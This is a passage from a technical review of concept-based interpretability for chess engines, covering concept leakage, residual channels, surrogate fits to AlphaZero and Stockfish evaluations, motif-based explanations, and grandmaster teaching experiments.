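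In the example, there is no uncertainty about the engine's move when the king is safe. When the king is unsafe, the engine pushes the pawn 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, or 0.36 bits averaged over all positions. The predicted values remove all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.36 bits. The result is the same for the predictor that answers "no" when the knight is on f6, because someone who knows that the king is unsafe can work out the knight's location from the wrong answer. Mistakes in the predictions can't cancel out leakage here, since both terms include the true values.

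The measure also fits neatly with completeness. Because the predicted values come from the input x,

I(y; x | c) = I(y; ĉ | c) + I(y; x | ĉ, c).

The left side is all the information the input gives about the decision beyond what the true concepts give. This information either leaks through the predicted values or doesn't reach the policy. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the leakage by this total, which would give a share between 0 and 1. In the example, the share is 1.

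Nobody knows these uncertainties exactly for a real model, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training two classifiers, one with the true concepts and one with both lists. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, using up to 10,000 examples and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all the settings, and they were most reliable with boosted decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be. In a preliminary test on trained bottlenecks, leakage fell as training put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Because all the data were artificial, this is good evidence that the method can rank models by leakage, but not that it gives accurate amounts for a chess network.

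A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two leakage measures to four kinds of concept model. The first compares how much predicted and true concepts reveal about the answer, and the second compares how much they reveal about other concepts.

| Model | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
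| Concept embedding model (several numbers per concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

*Measuring What Matters* explains that the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept values are clean because the decision doesn't use them, which makes the model look almost perfect. The figures come from one training run of each model, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

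### Adding a residual channel

If the list of concepts is incomplete, the agent will play worse unless its policy gets the missing information another way. A residual channel supplies it openly by giving the policy a set of unnamed numbers along with the named concept values.

Zabounidis and colleagues used this design for robots defending a goal in a game of tag. In the two-against-two game, nine numbers represented the three strategic concepts described earlier, and another 23 made up the residual. The defenders won 23% of simulated games with these concepts alone. Adding the residual raised this to 51%, though results varied widely between training runs. With the full list of concepts, which included the opponents' positions and orientations, they won 83% without any residual. The residual therefore made up for some of what the short list lacked, but less reliably than adding the missing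 concepts to the list.

The reward does not favor using the named concepts over the residual. The residual can carry its own copy of a concept such as king safety, and the policy can use that copy and ignore the named value. To discourage this, Zabounidis and colleagues adjust the activations during training to make the concepts and the residual less correlated. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also trains its agents' residuals to be uncorrelated with their concepts.

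A residual can still copy information from a concept after the correlation between them is removed. Suppose a concept k is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the residual is k². Their correlation is zero, yet the concept completely determines the residual. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) therefore also considers reducing their mutual information, which measures every kind of dependence but is harder to estimate than correlation.

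### How much of the decision the residual carries

An analyst can measure the residual's share by removing it. In a trained agent, this can be done by replacing the residual with its value from another position and counting how often the decision changes. The analyst can also train a new surrogate without the residual. The answer depends on how much the two channels overlap. Suppose the concepts alone recover 0.70 of the decisions, the residual alone recovers 0.80, and both together recover 1. Removing the residual when both are present lowers recovery by 0.30, but adding it when neither is present raises recovery by 0.80. Averaging over the two orders, as ConceptSHAP does, gives the residual a share of 0.55 and the concepts 0.45.

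Training a model without a residual makes the residual's share zero without improving the concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained language models whose final activations are the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Without the residual, the measured contribution of the concepts necessarily rose to 1.0. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31, where guessing gives 0.25. The residual therefore accounted for nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The 1.0 includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't mean that people could name everything.

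The other common test is to correct the concept values and see whether the decisions improve. Zabounidis and colleagues tried this when they moved their policies from simulation to real robots. Correcting all the concepts raised the win rate from 25% to 95% for agents without a residual, but the rate fell from 10% to 0% for agents with one.

The agents with a residual had only the three strategic concepts to correct, not positions and orientations, and this explains the difference at least as well as the residual does. When the researchers corrected just those three concepts in the agents without a residual, the win rate was 20%, no better than before. Each figure also comes from only 20 games.

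The effect is clearer in image classifiers. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models to recognise 200 species of birds from 22 concepts. Models with a small residual became more accurate when he corrected their concepts, but those with a residual of 500 numbers hardly changed. He then added a term to the training objective,

L_int = the average error in the answer when every concept has its true value,

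and the models with the large residual responded strongly to corrections as well. Even before any corrections, such a model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with little leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage can be benign, meaning that the extra information makes up for missing concepts while the information about each named concept stays where a correction can change it. As further evidence, he compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 were the same.

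This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the ordinary bottleneck does, but it is little help in judging how much of the decision those concepts account for. For example, a score could depend on five concepts with weights of 1 and 500 residual numbers with weights of 0.1. If all of them vary independently and by the same amount, the residual contributes half of the score's variance, even though the five largest weights all belong to concepts.

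A network's response to corrections has the same limitation. Espinosa Zarlenga also took an ordinary network, assigned a concept to each of 22 units in a late layer, and trained it with L_int but without requiring the units to predict their concepts. The network still responded to corrections, although the units were only one part of the layer. A strong response shows that the later part of a network can use a corrected value, but not how much of an uncorrected decision depends on that value.

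### Removing concepts on purpose

To test a residual channel, researchers need a task for which the concepts are known to be incomplete. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* points out that if the concepts are complete, the residual can only stay empty or duplicate them. Researchers therefore start with a complete list of concepts and delete most of it.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) shortened the lists of concepts for two collections of photographs. They cut the list for 200 bird species from 112 concepts to 22, which describe features such as the bill, wings and tail. They cut the list for 50 kinds of animal from 85 concepts to nine: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

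Their model adds 20 residual values and learns how these vary together with the concepts. When someone corrects a concept, the residual changes too. For one concept and one residual value, the expected change is

change in residual = (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in concept.

If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, correcting the concept from −1 to 2 raises the residual by 1.5. The model then converts the results into yes/no values and makes its decision. Marcou and colleagues also include the training term for corrected concepts.

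The table gives the accuracy before any corrections, in percent.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Bottleneck with yes/no values | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
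| Stochastic bottleneck with residual | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

With complete lists, the residual makes little difference. With short lists, it recovers most of the accuracy that the strict bottlenecks lose.

The concept embedding model shows how leakage can inflate a completeness score. It has no separate residual, but it represents each concept with 16 numbers instead of one. If an analyst took its 91.9% as the accuracy available from nine concepts, the completeness score would be (91.9 − 2) / (92.5 − 2) = 0.99. The linear classifier that received the true concept values was right 76.2% of the time, which gives a score of 0.82. A more flexible classifier might do better, but the model is clearly using information that the nine names don't describe.

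The same calculation fails for the birds, where the true values of 22 concepts give 84.9% accuracy and the ordinary network reaches only 64.8%. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the labels partly reveal the species even when a feature isn't visible. Correcting all 22 concepts raised the residual model's accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%, but some of that gain also comes from information in the labels that isn't in the photograph.

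Without the extra training term, the model still responded to corrections when it had 20 residual values, but with 500 its accuracy stayed almost flat. With the term, it responded strongly in both cases. Marcou and colleagues didn't compare their model with one that uses the same term but keeps the residual fixed during corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had already made fixed residuals work with this term, so it is unclear how much linking the residual to the concepts adds. Marcou and colleagues also warn that the link may be weak within a single input, in which case correcting a concept would barely change the residual.

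Twenty yes/no values have more than a million combinations, far more than needed to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. A residual of 20 values could therefore account for a large share of the decision.

### Choosing between lost accuracy and unnamed information

When the list of concepts is incomplete, designers have to give up either some accuracy or a full explanation in named concepts. A strict bottleneck loses accuracy. With the nine animal concepts, it was right 68% of the time instead of 92%. Allowing richer concept values recovers most of the accuracy through leakage, but the names then describe only part of the information in the values. A residual channel also recovers most of the accuracy, and makes it explicit that part of the decision doesn't come from the named concepts.

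Tapli and colleagues object to residual channels because they make the decision depend on more than concepts that people understand. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. The second point seems wrong about the model's own decisions. A policy that receives only pure concept values depends on nothing else, so those concepts fully explain its decisions even if they leave out information it needs to play well. For measuring completeness, an open residual channel is better than leakage because an analyst can remove it and see what changes.

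An analyst explaining an existing chess engine can avoid most of this by computing the concepts from the board instead of predicting them. But even a correctly computed value can carry more information than its name suggests. If a bishop counts as 3.3 pawns and a knight as 3.2, a material advantage of 3.3 can reveal that the extra piece is a bishop. To measure how much of the completeness score depends on such details, the analyst could round the material scores to the nearest whole pawn, which turns both 3.3 and 3.2 into 3, and refit the surrogate.

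## How much of a chess engine's judgement human concepts recover

When McGrath and colleagues fitted a surrogate to AlphaZero's value head, they computed the concepts from the board, so leakage from predicted values can't have affected the result. Their surrogate is

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + b),

where c₁ to cₖ are the concept values, each w is a weight and b is a constant. The hyperbolic tangent compresses the sum in the same way as the last step of the value head. They chose the weights to minimise the average absolute error,

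(1/N) Σ |v̂ₙ − vₙ|,

where vₙ is AlphaZero's evaluation of position n and N is 100,000. They preferred this to squared error, which gave piece values that were systematically too low. They repeated the fit for versions of the network saved throughout training, to see how the weights changed.

### AlphaZero's weights

The first fit used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the values for knights, bishops, rooks and queens approached the textbook 3, 3, 5 and 9. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) had already found similar values of 3.05, 3.33, 5.63 and 9.5 by predicting the results of AlphaZero's fast games from piece counts alone.

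Values like these depend on the scale of the engine's output. *PAWN* (2026) removed pieces from positions and measured the change in Stockfish's evaluation, which gave 3.77 pawns for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. It suggests the queen's value is this low because recent versions of Stockfish tie the evaluation to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Once a player is a piece down, losing more material changes those chances less and less.

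Compression alone can produce this pattern. Suppose an engine values a pawn at 0.15 and a queen at 1.35 before compressing the total with a hyperbolic tangent. From a level position, losing the pawn changes the evaluation by 0.149 and losing the queen changes it by 0.874, so the queen appears to be worth 5.9 pawns instead of 9. A surrogate without the same compression would predict the engine's evaluations badly even if they depended only on material.

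The second fit used the six Stockfish 8 terms described earlier, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights could be compared. Material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. In the version published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues added confidence intervals from three training runs. By that stricter standard, the weights for material and space already differed from zero at 2,000 steps, while those for king safety, threats and mobility differed only after 8,000. The weight for imbalance ended at about zero.

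Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, noticed much the same order when he looked through games between saved versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, while the one from 32,000 steps judged it well. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. This is good evidence that the weights reflect real changes in AlphaZero's play.

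But the weights don't show how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the six concepts recover. McGrath and colleagues set aside 30,000 positions for testing, yet neither the 2021 paper with its appendices nor the text of the 2022 article reports how closely the surrogate's predictions matched AlphaZero's evaluations.

A concept's weight can't replace that figure, because a concept can have a reliable effect and still explain little, as king safety did in an earlier example. If unrelated factors varied more, material's weight would stay about the same, but material would explain a smaller share of the variance.

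### Stockfish's network and its handwritten evaluation

For several years Stockfish contained both its old handwritten evaluation and a neural network, which became the main evaluation in version 12. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two in version 14.1. They sampled 100,000 positions from a collection that Leela had generated. For each position, they recorded the two evaluations and the values of the 13 concepts used in the handwritten evaluation.

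The handwritten evaluation is the sum of these 13 values, so a weighted sum recovers it perfectly. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted another weighted sum to the network's evaluation. They then used Shapley values, the method behind ConceptSHAP, to divide each fit's r² among the concepts.

| Concept | Share of r², network | Share of r², handwritten evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
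| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| The other seven together | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage, such as those with bishops on opposite colours. It adjusts the score from the other concepts, so its value probably depends on which side is ahead. Some of its large share may therefore come from information in the other concepts.

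The totals are the closest thing in these studies to a completeness score for a top engine's evaluation, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the network. Shapley shares should add up to the r² of the full fit, which would make it about 0.75, yet Pálsson and Björnsson write that the concepts explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's evaluation. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Perhaps the lower one describes how well the handwritten evaluation, with its original weights, predicts the network's, and the higher one allows new weights, but this is a guess. The concepts leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained, and possibly more than half. Overfitting is unlikely to matter much either way, with 13 concepts and 100,000 positions.

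The two evaluations agree on most of the basics. Both give the pieces roughly their textbook values, with the handwritten one slightly higher and the network slightly lower. In both, pawns gain value relative to the other pieces as the game goes on. Other things being equal, the network also favours the bishop pair, connected rooks, control of an open file and doubled pawns for the opponent, as a club player would expect.

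The two evaluations differ most over king safety. Its share is 0.086 in the handwritten evaluation and 0.019 in the network, less than a quarter as much. To see why, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The handwritten one often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. The network was better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. They conclude that the network does evaluate king safety, but in its own way. The examples fit that conclusion, but they were chosen by inspection, so it is unclear how much of the difference in share this explains.

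In the study, the network puts less weight on "winnable" than the handwritten evaluation does, yet the concept's share of r² is higher in the network. This can happen because a concept's share also depends on how much the evaluation varies for other reasons and on how much the concept overlaps with the other concepts on the list.

### From evaluations to moves

A surrogate with an r² of 0.75 would still be fairly poor at choosing moves. Suppose an engine's evaluations have a standard deviation of 1.5 pawns. The surrogate's errors then have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √0.25 = 0.75 pawns. If the engine rates its best move 0.3 pawns above the next one, that difference is smaller than the surrogate's typical error.

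How often the surrogate ranks two moves correctly depends on whether it makes similar errors for both. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it ranks the moves correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two moves lead to almost the same board, so the errors will tend to cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate is right 81% of the time. The r² is the same in both cases, so a study has to measure agreement on moves directly.

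### Predicting which continuations Stockfish prefers

In October 2026, Press and Golubev tested whether stated chess ideas can predict an engine's preferences in continuations that the explainer has not seen. When language models proposed motifs directly, the scores were very low, as described earlier. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first builds a library of motifs and then picks from it:

1. A language model writes a short program that returns true or false for any position.
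2. The researchers run it on 100,000 positions in which Stockfish rates the player to move 1.25 to 2.5 pawns better, and on 100,000 in which that player is worse by the same amount. "Ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones.
3. They keep the motif if this gap is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate one already in the library. The model sees the results and tries again, for 100 rounds.
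4. To explain why one move is better than another, they check the library against four positions that follow each move. They choose up to three motifs that fit these positions and have a large gap in general.

They then score the chosen motifs with the test described earlier, which counts only a motif's worst result across three groups of eight positions. A motif that is right about seven good positions, six bad ones and two near misses scores 2/8, or 25%. This strictness is useful because a motif that is true of every position gets all the good ones right but still scores zero.

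BinProp raised the average score of Fable 5 from 3.1% to 29.6% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.2% to 20.5%. Across all eight models, the average gain was 15.7 percentage points (95% interval 13.5 to 17.9). The smallest gain, 4.2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was within the margin of error. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these scores don't measure what the best current models could do.

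The scores also have no correction for chance, and a score of 29.6% does not mean that chess ideas explain 30% of Stockfish's choices. A program that tossed a fair coin for every position would be right about half the time in each group, but its score in the worst of eight groups would average 35%, which is higher than any of the eight models scored. This doesn't mean that the motifs contain less information than a coin. They score lower because neighbouring positions look alike, so a motif is often true in nearly all of them or nearly none, which gives it a very low score in at least one group.

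Press and Golubev's comparisons provide a more realistic baseline. For four of the models, they also chose motifs by general usefulness, without checking whether they fit each position. Scores fell from 17–23% to 1–15%. Choosing at random among motifs that passed the check worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking. So the gain comes largely from having a library of sensible motifs and discarding those that don't fit the position.

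The best motif any model selected for each position scored 66% on average. This suggests that better selection could help, but these best motifs were chosen using the correct answers. The best of 24 coin-tossing programs, chosen the same way, would average about 60%.

One of the study's experiments comes closer to measuring completeness. Press and Golubev drew sets of ten motifs and fitted a weighted sum of each set to Stockfish's evaluation. They then checked how often this surrogate favored the continuation that began with Stockfish's best move. Surrogates built from sets with higher motif scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66), which is good evidence that the motif score tracks useful chess knowledge. But the correlation doesn't show how high the agreement was, since it could be the same whether agreement ranged from 52% to 58% or from 70% to 90%.

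The test also leaves part of the engine's work to Stockfish, which supplies several moves of play. A motif then has to identify which of the resulting positions are good. A player who knows that the better line ends with a restricted enemy king still has to find that line. In every test position, the best move keeps an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, every other move reduces it to 0.5 or below, and the later positions have no pending check or obvious win of material. The test therefore excludes sharp tactics and choices between nearly equal moves.

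BinProp helped all eight models in Go and shogi, but in draughts Fable 5 scored 35.5% without it and 24.1% with it.

A different kind of test checks whether an explanation mentions the ideas that experts consider important. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split expert commentary on 125 positions into separate points and counted how many of those points appeared in commentary by language models. The best result was 60.9%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with access to chess tools. The tools cut GPT-5.4's share of false statements from 22.0% to 9.2% but left its coverage at about 44%, so making commentary more accurate doesn't necessarily make it more complete. Coverage is measured against what human annotators wrote, so a commentary could include all their points and still leave out what decided the engine's move.

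### How an average hides the difficult positions

Suppose, as an invented case, that a surrogate recovers 95% of an engine's moves in the easiest 90% of positions, such as recaptures and replies to check. In the remaining 10% it recovers only 20%. The overall figure is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%.

The average makes the explanation seem more complete than it is. In a game where the engine makes 40 moves, about four come from the difficult group, and the surrogate will miss three of those on average. These are likely to be the moves a player wanted explained. An analyst trying to improve the average also has little reason to work on them, because raising recovery in the easy positions from 95% to 98% adds as much to the average as raising it in the difficult ones from 20% to 47%.

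Averages can mislead even more for the value head. Suppose half of the positions are decided, with evaluations of 0.9 or −0.9 that material predicts exactly. The other half are balanced, with evaluations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and material predicts none of this variation. The variance of all the evaluations is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, and the variance of the errors is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The overall r² is therefore 0.99, although the surrogate is useless in the balanced positions.

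Some evidence suggests that recovery varies with the type of position. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. They suggest that the errors reflect a difference in search, because Stockfish extends its search until exchanges are over. Its handwritten formula is therefore never used to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange, while AlphaZero's network sometimes is. Concepts taken from that formula should therefore explain AlphaZero worst in such positions.

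Pálsson and Björnsson divided positions into eight game phases by the number of pieces left. Probes of Stockfish's network detected "winnable" and passed pawns better when fewer pieces remained, and detected material well in every phase. These results describe what the network represents, but the study gives no separate r² for the evaluation in each phase.

Human concepts may explain more or less of a network's decisions in unfamiliar positions. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied has a rating of 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to an amateur level in Chess960. Its decisions there are different and worse, so a completeness score from standard games is weak evidence about how well human concepts explain them.

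### A full measurement for a current engine

The evidence so far consists of weights without a measure of fit for AlphaZero, a fit with two conflicting totals for an old Stockfish network, and a motif score that is not tied to any network's decisions. A current version of Leela would be a good subject for a fuller measurement because its network is public and plays well without search. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Leela's BT5 network as a transformer with 240 million parameters and 15 layers that represents the board as 64 squares. The network gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and for each legal move.

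The measurement should cover three outputs separately:

| Output | Score | Zero point |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result from the value head | r² and average absolute error | Always predicting the average |
| Move probabilities from the policy head | Reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and how often the top moves match | A surrogate that knows only which moves are legal |
| Move played after a fixed amount of search | How often the moves match, and the cost of the mismatches | The same |

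The expected result counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A position with a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss has an expected result of 0.65, but so does one with a 30% chance of a win and 70% of a draw. The second position carries no risk of a loss, so the surrogate should also predict the three probabilities separately. A version for Stockfish would first need to convert the engine's scores, which are in hundredths of a pawn. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that these scores are not probabilities, and that each engine has its own approximate formula for converting them into expected results.

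The severity of a mismatch is the engine's evaluation of its own move minus its evaluation of the surrogate's move. Unlike the match rate, this measure distinguishes a surrogate whose mismatched moves are almost as good as the engine's from one that regularly loses a piece.

To predict the engine's moves, the surrogate should receive the change in each concept after every legal move. A second version could use the concept values at the end of the engine's expected line, which would represent sacrifices more fairly. Its score should be labelled separately because it relies on the engine's own calculation.

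Each score should also appear separately for different types of position, with the divisions fixed in advance:

- **Phase:** the number of pieces left on the board.
- **Balance:** whether the engine considers the game open or nearly decided.
- **Tactics:** whether a check, a capture that wins material or an unfinished exchange is on the board.
- **Closeness of the choice:** the gap between the engine's two best moves.
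- **Human agreement:** whether a network that predicts human moves, such as Maia-2, would choose the same move.
- **Familiarity:** ordinary games or Chess960.

If the analyst defined difficult positions as the ones the surrogate gets wrong, recovery there would be 0% by definition. The divisions should therefore depend only on the board, the engine and the human-move predictor. Combining all six as yes/no splits would give 64 groups, with an average of fewer than 500 positions each in a test set of 30,000. The analyst should instead report one division at a time and choose a few combinations beforehand.

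Rare types of position need extra sampling. Out of 1,000 random positions, only about 100 would belong to a group that makes up 10% of play. A recovery rate of 20% in that group would have a 95% interval from about 12% to 28%. Drawing 1,000 positions from that group alone narrows the interval to about 17.5% to 22.5%, if the positions are independent. The analyst can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each group by how often it occurs in ordinary games.

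Besides the random concepts and surrogates of increasing power in the procedure described earlier, two more baselines would help in chess. The first is a surrogate that receives only material, which shows how much the other concepts add. The second is how often another strong engine agrees with Leela. If Stockfish chooses Leela's move in 70% of positions and a surrogate with human concepts does so in 65%, much of the surrogate's success may come from positions where any strong player would make the same move. The surrogate's agreement with Leela in the 30% of positions where Stockfish disagrees is more informative.

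Finally, the analyst should test the whole procedure on an evaluation whose answer is known. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation is ideal because Pálsson and Björnsson showed that its 13 concepts account for all of it. With the full list, the score should be 1 in every type of position. If it is only 0.9 in endgames, the data or the fitting is faulty, and the same fault would make Leela's endgame evaluations look less explainable than they are. The analyst can then remove king safety from the list and check that the score falls, with the largest drop in positions where the handwritten king-safety term varies most.

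## What the unexplained part contains

The 13 concepts in Pálsson and Björnsson's fit left at least a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's evaluation unexplained. Some of that remainder may reflect chess knowledge that people lack, but a remainder can also come from faulty concept labels, a surrogate that is too simple, a network that weights familiar concepts differently than people do, or calculation several moves ahead. An analyst can test for each of these.

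### Sorting the remainder by cause

Errors in the labels limit how high the score can go. Suppose an engine's evaluation depends only on king safety, which has a variance of 1, and a player rates king safety with random errors that have a variance of 0.25. The best surrogate's r² is then 1/1.25 = 0.80, even though the engine uses nothing else. The analyst can detect this by asking a second player to rate the same positions. The two sets of ratings will have a correlation of 0.80, equal to the limit on r², and averaging them should raise r² to 1/1.125 ≈ 0.89. If the labels come from a function such as Stockfish's, whose errors are systematic, the analyst can instead add another programmer's definition of the concept and see whether the score rises.

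A surrogate that is too simple leaves some of the variation in the engine's evaluations unexplained even when the concepts are complete. Trying more powerful surrogates helps, but the analyst can't be sure that any of them is powerful enough. A more direct test uses pairs of different positions with the same concept values, because any surrogate must give both positions in a pair the same prediction. If the pairs are typical, the smallest average squared error that any surrogate could achieve is half the average squared difference between the engine's two evaluations. Suppose the evaluations have a variance of 0.25, a weighted sum of the concepts leaves 36% of it unexplained, and the average squared difference within pairs is 0.06. The unavoidable error is then 0.03, or 12% of the variance, so the other 24 percentage points come from the surrogate.

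An engine may also weight familiar concepts differently than people do. A surrogate that learns its own weights adjusts for this, but it can't change the weights inside a concept, such as the value Stockfish's threats function gives each kind of threat. The analyst can split the concept into its parts and fit the surrogate again. Fitting openings and endgames separately will show whether the weights depend on the phase of the game. If the score rises, the engine was using familiar facts but weighting them differently.

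Concepts computed on the current board can miss what happens a few moves later. To test for look-ahead, the analyst can play out the pending captures, or follow the engine's expected line, and compute the concepts on the resulting board. Look-ahead matters even for a network without search, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence of it to longer plans and alternative moves. But this test can miss some cases, because a network can also override its look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles where Leela did this, and a surrogate that followed the winning line in them would predict the wrong move.

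Missing concepts are the hardest to test for, because the analyst has to guess what they are. McGrath and colleagues suggest comparing the positions where a prediction succeeds with those where it fails, to find what each group has in common. The analyst can then write any shared feature as a function, add it to the list of concepts and check whether the score rises on new positions. How much each cause seems to explain depends on the order of the tests, because a powerful surrogate may compute what a missing concept would have supplied without being given the concept.

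### The largest errors in the AlphaZero study

McGrath and colleagues looked for such a shared feature in the largest errors of their probe for Stockfish 8's total score, and found the queen captures mentioned earlier. Using layer 10 of the fully trained network, they examined the test positions with squared errors above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000. The prediction was too favourable to White in 12 of these, and White could take Black's queen in all 12.

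An exchange in progress would produce this error. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White is about to recapture. White is a queen down, so Stockfish's formula gives a score of about −9 pawns, but the recapture will leave the sides level. AlphaZero's network has to account for the recapture because its search can stop halfway through an exchange. A probe trained on the network's activations will therefore predict a score much closer to zero than −9.

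The pattern is very unlikely to be luck. Even if White could take a queen in one position out of ten, the chance of finding this in all 12 positions would be one in a trillion. McGrath and colleagues also report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried. In 2021 they wrote that White could often take the queen without an exchange, but in 2022 they described the capture as part of an exchange. Either way, the formula scores the board before the capture.

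But the probe makes these errors when predicting a concept, not AlphaZero's decisions. A surrogate for the value head would probably fail in the same positions, but the probe's errors don't test this directly. They also cover only 0.04% of the test positions, and McGrath and colleagues expect that many other errors are simply failures of the probe.

The same study used an algorithm that needs no concept labels to break AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. An unexplained pattern could represent a new idea about chess or a familiar one that nobody recognised.

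### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the 2025 study mentioned earlier, searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lack. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines that it had also considered. They then looked for the concept vector v that minimises

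Σ |vᵢ|

while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is those along an inferior one. The concept is therefore something that the preferred line has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so in practice the calculation needs a margin by which the preferred line must win.

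To check the method, a version of it was applied to concepts with known labels. At layer 19, the vectors ranked new pairs of positions correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. Guessing would be right about half the time.

They then filtered the unlabelled concepts in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
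- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of AlphaZero's activations, first for positions from grandmasters' games and then for positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

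"New" has a narrow meaning here, because the filter compares the positions that arise in two collections of games, not what people and AlphaZero know. Both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network. A plan that every grandmaster understands could pass if it rarely occurs in human games, perhaps because opponents avoid it. A plan could also pass on a very small difference in error. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what is new to people is partly subjective, and their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

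Four grandmasters took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
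|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles. With the larger standard error, the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero, which is moderate evidence of a real improvement.

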